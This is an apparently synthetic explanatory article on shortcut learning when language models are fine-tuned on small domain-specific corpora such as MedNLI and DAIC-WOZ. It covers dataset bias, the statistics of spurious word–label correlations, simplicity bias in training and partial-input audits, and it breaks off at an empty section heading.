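# Shortcut learning from small domain-specific text corpora, and whether external resources correct it

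## What shortcuts are and why small corpora matter

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model learns a rule that gives the right answers on its training data but is not the rule the task's designers intended. The model can then score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This risk is of particular interest when a language model learns from a small corpus (a collection of texts) in one specialist field, and when researchers hope that material from outside the corpus will correct the problem.

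Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose an NLI model for hospital notes answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis reports a normal finding. Given the premise "Aorta is mildly tortuous and calcified" and the hypothesis "the aorta is normal", it answers correctly, but it would give the same answer without the premise.

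That pair comes from MedNLI, a corpus of 14,049 clinical sentence pairs that Romanov and Shivade built with the help of four clinicians (*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, 2018). A model that follows only the "normal" rule is a simplification, but Herlihy and Rudinger (*MedNLI Is Not Immune*, 2021) found that phrases such as "normal heart rhythm" and "normal head CT" are among the strongest markers of the contradiction label. They gave the name "Everything Is Fine" to the habit behind these phrases, in which the clinician contradicts a sentence about illness by negating it or asserting good health. Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8% carry the contradiction label. A classifier that never sees the premise also does far better than chance on the whole corpus.

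### The basic terms

A shortcut is a rule that predicts labels well in the training corpus but differs from the rule the task should test. Here the shortcut is "normal finding, therefore contradiction". It depends on a dataset bias, which is a link between a feature and a label that comes from how people sampled or annotated the corpus rather than from the task.

Both sampling and annotation probably contributed to shortcuts in MedNLI. Its premises come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and few true statements about intensive-care patients describe them as healthy. The annotation instructions may have added to this. They gave clinicians an example of a false statement about a diabetic patient, which was that the patient's insulin levels "are normal without any medications".

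An annotation artifact is a bias that arises from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled the examples. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which studied SNLI, a large general-purpose NLI corpus in which crowd workers wrote hypotheses about photo captions. The SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailed sentence, and "animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most characteristic of entailment. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the sample sentence caused the habit, and the same caution applies to the word "normal" in MedNLI. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that artifacts do not make any single example wrong. The label on the aorta pair is correct, for instance, and the problem is how often certain words appear with certain labels across the corpus.

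A domain is a body of text with a shared subject, genre and source, such as intensive-care notes. In-domain performance is the score on held-out examples from the same corpus as the training data. Held-out MedNLI pairs have the same authors and the same kind of patient as the training pairs, so the "normal" rule works nearly as well on them.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were at the other two corners. Moons were also smaller. The network could therefore sort every picture correctly by shape, size or position, and testing it on similar pictures could not show which it used. It used position, which became clear only when it was tested on pictures that broke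 the link between shape and position.

A counterexample is an example for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. For the clinical model, one would be the premise "Head CT was unremarkable" with the hypothesis "The patient had a normal head CT", where the right answer is entailment. In MedNLI, about one in six pairs that fit the "Everything Is Fine" pattern are counterexamples, but a model can still gain accuracy by learning a rule that is right about five times in six.

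### Why specialist corpora are small and narrow

Expert time is the most obvious constraint. The four MedNLI clinicians took six weeks to work through 4,683 premises, and there wasn't enough money or time to collect several labels per pair, as was done for SNLI. MedNLI has 11,232 training pairs, while a common training portion of MultiNLI, a general-purpose corpus that crowd workers wrote, has 206,175.

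MedNLI is large for its field. *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning* (Spasic and Nenadic, 2020) reviewed 110 studies from 2015 to 2018 and found that most used hundreds or thousands of documents, even where far more were available. One study used 562 documents out of 2.5 million. Annotation was the bottleneck. Little seems to have changed since. *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification* (Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of annotated documents in a clinical study at 200 to 500.

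Privacy law makes the shortage worse, because it rules out crowd workers for most patient records and keeps the notes inside the institution that produced them. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) describes a French team that trained a language model on more than 300,000 emergency notes from one hospital but could not lawfully extend the work to a second. Researchers also rarely share their datasets. Rahman, Guellil and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing for geriatric syndromes*, found that of 65 studies of conditions common in old age, such as falls and delirium, one had published its dataset and two offered access on request. Researchers use substitutes instead. *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French* (2026) mentions machine-translated English records, synthetic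 notes and published case reports, and describes case reports as a more distant substitute for real clinical text.

These pressures produce corpora that are narrow as well as small. Most of the studies that Spasic and Nenadic reviewed used data only from the researchers' own institution. A single annotation protocol narrows a corpus further. Only seven of the 65 studies that Rahman and colleagues reviewed supplied their annotation guidelines, so outsiders usually cannot check what the instructions might have encouraged annotators to do.

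Even a fairly broad corpus can reflect how it was annotated. *GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026) contains brain-scan reports from five Scottish health boards, making it more varied than most such collections. To save time, the annotators corrected the output of an existing program instead of labelling the reports from scratch. The team warns that findings the program missed may be under-represented in the final labels.

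More data of the same kind makes a corpus larger but no less narrow. The ISOT fake-news corpus holds about 45,000 articles, and all of its genuine ones come from the Reuters newswire. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Collecting ten times as many articles from the same outlets would not remove this bias.

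A small corpus can also look sufficient. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that training on 600 discharge notes gave at least 95% of the performance reached with 10,000, for all ten diagnoses they tried. This is useful for planning an annotation budget, but the test notes came from the same database as the training notes, so the result doesn't show whether 600 notes are enough to learn the intended rule. Small samples also produce misleading patterns by chance, even when people collect them without bias.

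### Tasks, training and scores

Besides NLI, four tasks recur in research on shortcuts in specialist text.

- Argument mining means finding the sentences that make an argument, such as "We should reduce plastic use, because it minimizes ocean pollution". Corpora disagree about what counts as one. Many are also small: when Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, required 500 training and 150 evaluation examples per label, two in five of the datasets they checked fell short.
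- Named entity recognition means marking the words that name a thing of a given type, for instance "ischaemic stroke" in a brain-scan report.
- Relation extraction means linking such items, for instance attaching "old" to "ischaemic stroke" to record that the stroke was not recent.
- Depression detection means judging from an interview whether the interviewee is depressed. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, describe the main corpora, which are tiny: DAIC-WOZ has 189 participants and the Italian ANDROIDS corpus 116. In DAIC-WOZ an animated interviewer draws on a fixed stock of 191 prompts. This makes interviews comparable, and it also gives a model something to learn from other than the participant's own words.

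Most of the models in this research were trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of general text, and fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of the task. During fine-tuning, a model can pick up the biases of a small corpus. Chaturvedi and colleagues maintain that many specialist clinical tasks still require fine-tuning, even though large language models can now attempt them without it. But their pilot comparison used ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

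Researchers score these systems in several ways, and the choice of method affects whether a shortcut shows up. For example, a test set might have 100 clinical pairs and two labels, "contradiction" and "other", and a model might answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis reports a normal finding and "other" otherwise.

| True label | Normal finding in hypothesis? | Pairs | Model's answer | Correct |
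|---|---|---|---|---|
| contradiction | yes | 16 | contradiction | 16 |
| contradiction | no | 4 | other | 0 |
| other | yes | 4 | contradiction | 0 |
| other | no | 76 | other | 76 |

Accuracy is 92%. For the contradiction class, precision (the share of "contradiction" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true contradictions that the model finds) are both 16/20. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.80 for "contradiction" and 0.95 for "other". Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the class F1 scores, here 0.875. Rare and common classes count equally, so macro F1 shows when a model does poorly on a rare class.

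It does not reveal this shortcut, because the failures occur in both classes, but worst-group accuracy does. To compute worst-group accuracy, the researcher divides the test set in advance by label and another attribute, such as a giveaway word or the source of the text, and reports the lowest accuracy in any group, which is 0% here.

Real models rarely rely entirely on a shortcut. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained model, on MultiNLI and grouped the sentence pairs by label and by whether a negation word such as "never" appeared. Average accuracy was 82.5%, but accuracy on the worst group was 65.7%. Researchers can define such groups only if they already suspect the shortcut.

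### External resources, and three questions about them

An external resource is anything that researchers bring in from outside the corpus. The main kinds are:

- labelled examples from other corpora, such as SNLI pairs for a clinical NLI model;
- terminologies, which list a field's concepts and the relations between them (in the Unified Medical Language System, for instance, diabetes is a disorder of the endocrine system);
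- unlabelled text, such as hospital notes or the abstracts of medical articles;
- pretrained general-purpose models;
- generated examples, which a person or a program writes for the purpose, sometimes as deliberate counterexamples.

External resources vary in how independent they are of the corpus they supplement. Romanov and Shivade tried general NLI pairs, a medical terminology and word representations learned from unlabelled text. Some of that text came from MIMIC-III, the database that also supplied their premises. They reported gains from outside labelled data and from domain knowledge, both measured on MedNLI's own test pairs.

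Whether such gains mean that a model relies less on shortcuts is a separate matter. Studies often run together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does in-domain accuracy rise?
2. Does accuracy on other data rise?
3. Does reliance on the shortcut fall?

The corresponding tests for the clinical model would use held-out MedNLI pairs, pairs from another hospital's notes, and pairs in which a normal finding is true.

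In-domain accuracy can rise while accuracy elsewhere gets worse. Verma compared a simple word-counting classifier with DistilBERT, a compact pretrained model, on the ISOT corpus. DistilBERT did better on held-out articles, with an F1 of 0.9993, but it lost 12.9 points of average precision (how well a model ranks fake articles above genuine ones) when the test articles covered different topics from the training articles. The simpler classifier lost 5.2 points. The pretrained model seems to have exploited the shortcut more efficiently on this corpus.

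*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports a more drastic case. A model fine-tuned on an Urdu news corpus, in which fake articles were 3.4 times as long as real ones, scored an F1 of 0.929 in-domain. On a second Urdu corpus, where both kinds of article were long, it called 99.7% of the articles fake, although half were real. These counts establish the collapse, but the reported macro F1 of 0.005 cannot be right, because a model that labels almost every article fake on a balanced test set gets a macro F1 of about one third. The reported figure is consistent with the F1 of the "real" class alone.

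Accuracy on other data is also an imperfect measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut. It can fall for unrelated reasons. The F1 of Verma's simple classifier dropped from 0.99 to 0.81 on new topics, but most of the drop disappeared once the test set had the same proportion of fake articles as before. In argument mining, accuracy may fall because the second corpus defines "argument" differently. Accuracy can also stay high while the model still relies on the shortcut, if the second corpus has the same bias. Negation is associated with contradiction in SNLI, MultiNLI and MedNLI, so a model that relies on negation words in one can do the same in another with little loss of accuracy.

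For this reason, defining shortcuts purely by failure on new data, as Geirhos and colleagues do, would be a mistake. Counterexamples, where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, are more direct evidence. Even with counterexamples, a researcher has to watch the in-domain score. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) states the usual goal as improving performance on unfamiliar data while preserving good performance on familiar data. These aims can conflict, because a shortcut does predict labels in the corpus it came from, and a model that gives it up may score lower there.

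## Why narrow samples produce misleading patterns

A word can come to predict a label for reasons unrelated to the task, either by chance in a small sample or because of how people chose or wrote the examples. Collecting more text of the same kind removes the effects of chance but not the effects of how the examples were chosen or written. Training makes the problem worse because it tends to favour a simple rule over the intended one when both fit the examples.

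### Chance patterns

Suppose a corpus has two equally common labels, and 2,000 of its words each occur in exactly five documents. If these words are unrelated to the labels, the chance that all five documents containing a given word share a label is 2 × 0.5⁵, or one in sixteen. About 125 of the words will therefore look like perfect predictors. With ten documents per word, the expected number falls to about four, and with twenty it is close to zero. The problem is worst in small corpora because so many of their words are rare.

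Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistical test to separate such accidents from real bias. For each word they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under a given label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word is uninformative (1/2 for two balanced labels, 1/3 for three). A word with all five occurrences under one label has a z of 2.2. That would be notable for a single word chosen in advance, but not for the most extreme of 2,000. The usual remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of words tested. At a level of 0.01, this puts the threshold for 2,000 words at about 4.4, so the test flags none of the 125. How lopsided a word must be to cross the threshold depends heavily on how often it occurs:

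| Occurrences of the word | Share under one label needed to flag it |
|---|---|
| 5 | impossible |
| 20 | 99% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 52% |

The test therefore misses real bias in rare words, so finding no bias in a few hundred clinical notes is weak evidence that they are unbiased.

In a large corpus, the z-statistic can be high even for words that are only very slightly skewed toward one label. Some words in SNLI are strongly skewed. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 training examples with "nobody" that are labeled contradiction and 13 that are not, which gives a z of about 68. But the words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which are common and only mildly skewed.

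Mild skews seem to affect models too. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a version of the pretrained model ALBERT that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. Its average probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. The gap was 2 points for a different model fine-tuned on RTE, an NLI corpus about a hundredth the size of SNLI. Single words are unnatural inputs, as they acknowledge, so these figures are only a rough guide to how the models treat whole sentences.

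Ordinary testing tends to expose chance patterns, because they fail on held-out documents from the same source and a model that relies on them loses in-domain accuracy. Patterns that come from how the sample was selected, however, recur in the held-out documents and raise the score.

### Selection bias does not shrink

Gardner and colleagues represent selection with a simple model of an annotator. The annotator draws examples from a pool in which a word appears equally often with each of two labels. Whenever the word appears with the label that seems less natural, the annotator throws the example away with probability r and draws again. For every example with the favoured label, 1 − r examples with the other label survive, so the favoured label's share among examples containing the word is

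1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r at 0.5, the formula gives a share of 67% regardless of the number of examples. The observed share will typically be within about 10 points of 67% at 20 occurrences and within about one point at 2,000, so more data only estimate the biased share more precisely. (The variance printed in the paper has an extra square, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Over the same range, the expected z rises from 1.5 to 15. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer flagged words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole corpus because the test had less power to detect the bias in the smaller sample, even though that sample was just as biased.

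Adding annotators reduces misleading patterns only if their habits differ. Individual preferences for certain phrases can offset each other, but MedNLI's four clinicians shared the same instructions and source material, and habits that come from these do not average out.

Bias can also arise when annotators don't introduce it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of restaurant reviews by people who like pizza and dislike sushi. In that sample, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but reviews by people with other tastes could reverse the pattern.

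### Why training favours the simple rule

Whether a model uses a biased feature depends partly on how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the model can extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these properties predictivity and availability. The word "normal" is highly available to a clinical NLI model, while the relation between a premise and a hypothesis is harder to extract.

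A linear toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the shortcut's strength with how often it is right. The shortcut outweighs the intended feature when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature in the input, and α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature to outweigh it, compared with more than five times as strong if it is right 60% of the time.

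In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the preference for simplicity in terms of description length. Their idealised learner picks the shortest rule, measured in bits, that fits all the training examples. On this account, a shortcut is a rule that is shorter than the intended one and gives the same output on every training input.

One of their examples is recognising strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data are all the strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A list of those two can be shorter than a rule that counts, but it fails on every longer string that qualifies.

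Choosing a shortcut that fits the training data is reasonable by the usual standard. If a rule of L bits fits n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. For a 100-bit rule and 11,232 examples (the size of MedNLI's training set), the bound is below 0.7% at 95% confidence. The bound applies to shortcuts as well as the intended rule, but only on text from the same source.

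Real corpora usually contain some counterexamples, so a pure shortcut does not fit every example. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) accounts for these counterexamples by adding the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to record the labels given the rule's predictions. A more complex rule lowers this total only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to save more bits than its longer description adds.

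Suppose there are two labels, and the intended rule predicts them perfectly but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is right five times in six, recording the labels with it takes 0.65 bits per example, so the intended rule gives a shorter total description after about 1,500 examples. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, recording the labels takes only 0.08 bits per example, and the intended rule doesn't give a shorter total until about 12,400 examples.

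Marty and colleagues tested their account on images of handwritten digits, where colour was the easy but unreliable cue. Across the configurations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The switch was gradual in real networks, and the predictions may not be as precise for language.

More data from a biased source does not weaken the bias, but it adds counterexamples, which can lead a model to learn the intended rule. If selection has removed all the counterexamples, more of the same data cannot help. Marty and colleagues also found that too much data could hurt, because with enough examples their networks abandoned the more robust rule for complex cues specific to one source.

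The order in which a model learns also matters. In standard classifier training, an example's influence is proportional to how far the model's probability for the right label falls short of 1. As *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, examples that a model already handles well therefore do little to make it learn further features.

If a shortcut predicts the correct label for 990 of 1,000 examples in a two-label task and the wrong one for the other ten, a model that relies only on the shortcut settles at about 99% confidence. At that point, the 990 examples push its confidence up as strongly as the ten counterexamples push it down (990 × 0.01 = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9). Both groups still push the model towards the intended rule, but their combined push is now about 20, compared with 500 when training began.

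LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove an extreme version of this for a small network. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, but a third input matches the label in all but a few counterexamples. The network learns to use the third input first, and does so exponentially fast. If the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the inputs grow longer, the trained network is right on almost all ordinary examples and wrong on almost all counterexamples. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the intended rule without the shortcut present. The proof assumes fresh examples at every training step, so a limited sample does not cause the failure.

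When counterexamples make up a fixed share of the data, the intended rule can catch up with the shortcut. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified calculation, this takes more than four times as long when the share is 1% as when it is 10%. Their simulations also suggest that the network keeps the shortcut after learning the intended rule.

The evidence from language models broadly agrees, though much of it comes from older systems. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) found that BERT-type models picked up words strongly associated with a label very early in fine-tuning, and rarer, more informative words later. Models learn some shortcuts sooner than others. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) reports that models began using word overlap before links between words and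 labels, perhaps because they need hundreds of training steps to learn those links.

Simplicity may also not be the real cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, and that these patterns happen to be simple. In a small corpus, counterexamples are at the same disadvantage under either explanation.

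### What outside data can change

When researchers pool several sources, the link between a word w and a label y in the combined data is a weighted average:

P_mix(y | w) = Σ_s P(s | w) × P_s(y | w)

Here P_s(y | w) is the share of word w's uses in source s that carry label y, and P(s | w) is the share of all the word's uses that come from that source. Suppose a word occurs 20 times in a clinical corpus, and 18 of those uses are in contradictions. The table shows the effect of adding outside examples.

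| Outside uses of the word | Contradictions among them | Contradictions in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 90% |
| 20 | 33% | 62% |
| 180 | 33% | 39% |
| 180 | 60% | 63% |

Adding 180 unbiased uses of the word from an outside corpus lowers the share to about 39%, close to the one third expected with three labels. The word's z falls from 5.4 to 1.7, so the test would no longer flag it. The improvement is much smaller if the outside corpus is biased in the same direction, as general-purpose NLI corpora are for negation words.

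The weights depend on how often the word occurs in the outside data, not on the total size of that data. A specialist term that never appears there stays at 90%, even if researchers add a million more sentences without it. Outside data should therefore help most with ordinary words such as "normal" and least with the domain's distinctive vocabulary.

Dilution also changes only the average across the pooled data. Among the clinical examples that contain the word, 90% are still labelled contradiction, so a model that can recognise which corpus a text came from can keep using the shortcut on clinical text.

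The formula has no term for outside resources without task labels. Marty and colleagues suggest another way pretraining might help, though they did not test it. A model that has already learned much of the structure of its data would need fewer extra bits for the intended rule, so a smaller corpus could be enough to teach it. Pretraining could also make a shortcut easier to learn, as DistilBERT's larger performance drops on new topics in Verma's fake-news study suggest.

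### Whether full balance is possible or desirable

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single word should predict the label. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review, because it can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They accept that a system built only to classify reviews accurately would do well to use the word. Much of the disagreement about balancing words across labels is about which of these purposes a corpus serves.

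Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that fully balancing a dataset is neither attainable nor desirable. In their toy corpus of four reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, yet a model can memorise the four pairs and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs as well would only move the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document would leave a model nothing to learn the task from.

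They also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. Readers fill gaps with likely assumptions, such as that a person who receives a gift is pleased, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn these assumptions.

The argument that curators cannot remove every correlation is sound, but few attempt to. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can improve performance on new data, and they make an exception for social stereotypes, where a default assumption can do harm. They leave open whether partial balancing could remove the harmful patterns and keep the useful ones.

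An experiment by Serrano and colleagues suggests that misleading patterns are hard to remove by reweighting training examples. They tried to even out how thousands of words were distributed across labels in four datasets, and succeeded in three. After fine-tuning on the reweighted data, models for two of those three datasets still did significantly better on examples where a word appeared with its usual label. For the third, the evidence of bias had been weak even before reweighting. Correlations between word pairs and labels grew stronger in all three datasets. In SNLI, the average imbalance for a sample of pairs rose from 0.059 to 0.122.

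The evidence of bias weakened, but the study reports significance levels, which do not show how large the remaining bias was. Reweighting also makes the same few counterexamples count for more without adding variety, which Serrano and colleagues think may partly explain why it failed. New examples from outside would not have that weakness.

Eisenstein's reply to Gardner and colleagues is more useful for deciding what to correct. He shows that even in a tiny artificial grammar, some word will correlate with the label unless several probabilities take exact values, so some correlation is almost inevitable in real text. He therefore treats correlation with the label as necessary but not sufficient for a harmful shortcut. It also matters whether changing the word would change the right answer. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, while replacing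 "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. That judgement requires someone who knows the task and can't be replaced by a statistic computed from the corpus.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws a similar distinction and argues that, in language tasks, the label does depend on most suspect features. Training a model to ignore those features is the wrong aim. The agency name in the ISOT news corpus is irrelevant to whether a story is true, so a model should disregard it. But changing "normal" to "abnormal" in a clinical hypothesis can change the right answer, so a model has to use the word together with the premise. Outside data that only reduce the share of "normal" hypotheses labeled as contradictions to a third may not teach the model to do that.

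## Audits that hide part of the input

A partial-input test can find cues that word counts miss because the researcher didn't think to count them. The researcher removes something the task needs, such as the premise in NLI, and trains a model on what is left. If the model still beats guessing, the remaining text must contain clues to the label that the task's designers did not intend.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, break the test into four steps:

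1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the shortened training examples.
4. Score it on the shortened test examples.

The researcher then compares the score with a majority baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues helped establish this test as standard in 2018, when their classifier labelled 67% of SNLI test pairs correctly without the premises, against a baseline of 34.3%.

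### MedNLI without the premises

Herlihy and Rudinger trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on MedNLI's hypotheses alone. It reached a micro F1 of 62.6 on the 1,422 test pairs, against a baseline of 33.3. Micro F1 equals percentage accuracy here because each pair has exactly one label. Romanov and Shivade had reported a similar score of 61.9 when they released the corpus, but had not looked into the cause.

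A classifier that could identify the label from about 44% of the hypotheses and guessed the rest at random would score 62.6%, because a third of its guesses would be right. The share of hypotheses from which the label can be identified may therefore be well below 62.6%. Still, 62.6% is a better baseline than the 33.3% expected from guessing for any MedNLI model, including those that use terminologies or extra clinical text.

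The classifier's answers on the test set were:

| True label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 255 | 151 | 68 |
| neutral | 126 | 290 | 58 |
| contradiction | 69 | 60 | 345 |

Contradictions were the easiest to spot. The classifier found 73% of them, and 73% of its "contradiction" answers were right. Just over half of its 532 mistakes confused entailment with neutral.

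To see which words gave the labels away, Herlihy and Rudinger used pointwise mutual information (PMI). This compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

With three equally common labels, a word spread evenly across them has a PMI of 0, and a word found under only one label has a PMI of log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A word can reach this maximum with very few occurrences, so rare words would dominate a ranking by raw PMI. Herlihy and Rudinger therefore left out words that occurred fewer than five times and added 50 to every count. A word with five occurrences, all in contradictions, then has counts of 55, 50 and 50, and its PMI drops to 0.09. With 50 such occurrences, its PMI would be 0.58.

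The top markers of entailment included hedged or general terms, such as "possible", "frequent", "high risk" and "comorbidities". Neutral hypotheses tended to mention common conditions and habits, such as "smoking", "obesity" and "joint pain". Besides the phrases about normal findings, the markers of contradiction included "no treatment" and "no history of falls". Length was of little use for predicting the label, because hypotheses averaged between five and six words under every label.

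Each of these expressions is rare. The fifteen strongest markers of contradiction together occur in at most about 4% of contradictions, too few to explain how the classifier identified 73%. This is probably in part because the researchers joined each multi-word medical term into a single unit for the ranking, so "normal heart rhythm" and "normal vision" counted as unrelated. The classifier's input was ordinary text, so it could learn from the word "normal" wherever it occurred.

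Herlihy and Rudinger then restored the premises to test three guesses about how the clinicians had written their hypotheses. They used Medical Subject Headings, a hierarchical vocabulary of medical terms, to find the premise-hypothesis pairs that fit each guess.

| Heuristic | Pattern | Example | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | The hypothesis has a more general term for something in the premise | "clindamycin" becomes "antibiotic" | entailment, 45.2% |
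| Probable cause | The hypothesis offers a plausible cause for a condition in the premise | drug overdose as the cause of an altered mental state | neutral, 57.8% |
| Everything Is Fine | The hypothesis shares a term with the premise and adds a negation or a sign of good health | a heart condition becomes a normal heart | contradiction, 83.8% |

If a pattern were unrelated to the labels, each label would have about a third of the matching pairs. A statistical test rejected this for all three patterns, but only "Everything Is Fine" predicts its label well enough to be much use as a shortcut on its own. The reported test statistic (874.71) implies that this pattern fits only about 750 of the corpus's 14,049 pairs.

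The hypernym pattern is arguably not an artifact, because a model that infers that a patient on clindamycin is on an antibiotic is doing the task.

### Filtering out the easy pairs

Herlihy and Rudinger also divided MedNLI into easy and difficult pairs using AFLite, an adversarial filtering algorithm. For the hypothesis-only version, it works as follows:

1. Represent each hypothesis as the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how words are used. The vectors came from a model trained on MIMIC-III notes.
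2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random sample of 5,620 hypotheses, and test each one on hypotheses outside its sample.
3. For each hypothesis, calculate the share of these tests in which the classifier gave the right label.
4. Move the 500 hypotheses with the highest shares to the easy set, as long as their shares are above 75%.
5. Repeat until fewer than 500 hypotheses qualify in a round or fewer than 5,620 remain. The remainder is the difficult set.

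Without retraining, the fastText classifier scored 0.63 on the full test set, 0.65 on the easy part and 0.40 on the difficult part, where it barely beat the majority baseline of 0.37. Some of this drop is expected, because the filter removes examples that simple classifiers can label from the hypothesis, and fastText is a simple classifier.

The size of the difficult set is also unclear. Scores of 0.65 and 0.40 average to 0.63 only if about a tenth of the test pairs are difficult, but the stopping rule should leave at least 5,120 pairs, over a third of the corpus. Either way, there are too few difficult test pairs to distinguish 0.40 from 0.37.

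A difficult subset can be a useful test, but training only on difficult examples may not remove the bias. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, creating a new artifact. Filters also miss cues that their classifiers cannot detect. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice corpus whose creators filtered the answers using partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model given the full input, then solved it easily.

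### Interviews without the participant

The equivalent test for a dialogue removes one of the speakers. In DAIC-WOZ, a human operator in another room selected the prompts of Ellie, the animated interviewer. The depression label is a screening result, not a diagnosis, and comes from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression that participants filled in before the interview. A total of 10 or more out of 24 counts as depressed, and Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, puts 57 of the 189 participants in this group.

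Several teams had reported better results when their models read Ellie's prompts as well as the participant's answers, and argued that the prompts provided useful context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the prompts were giving away the label. They trained separate models on each speaker's words, using two designs. One was Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links words to the interviews they occur in and ignores their order. The labels of the official test set were not public, so they evaluated the models on the 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The macro F1 scores were:

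| Model | Participant only | Ellie only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The combined version labeled a participant depressed only if the participant-only and Ellie-only models both did. It scored 0.90, the highest score anyone had reported on this corpus from text alone.

Small differences in score mean little with only 35 interviews. The published scores for each class imply that the Longformer made nine errors with the participant's words and five with Ellie's, and that the GCN made five and four. The GCN's apparent advantage with Ellie's prompts is therefore a difference of one interview.

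The location of the models' cues is stronger evidence. The GCN gives every word a probability of indicating depression. The words it linked to depression were spread throughout the interview in participants' speech, but in Ellie's they clustered after the halfway point, mostly where she asks about past mental health problems. A Longformer trained only on the second half of Ellie's prompts scored 0.84, the same as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

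In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined, the GCN relied on only four of Ellie's questions, and "have you been diagnosed with depression" was not among them. Ellie could ask anyone that question, but asking how long ago the diagnosis was makes sense only after a yes. The follow-up therefore reveals the answer even when the participant's words are missing.

The cue carries some information, since a past diagnosis plausibly makes current depression more likely. But it depends on how Ellie's operator chose follow-up questions, and a model's success with it is not evidence that the model can recognise depression in what a person says.

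### The same test on three corpora

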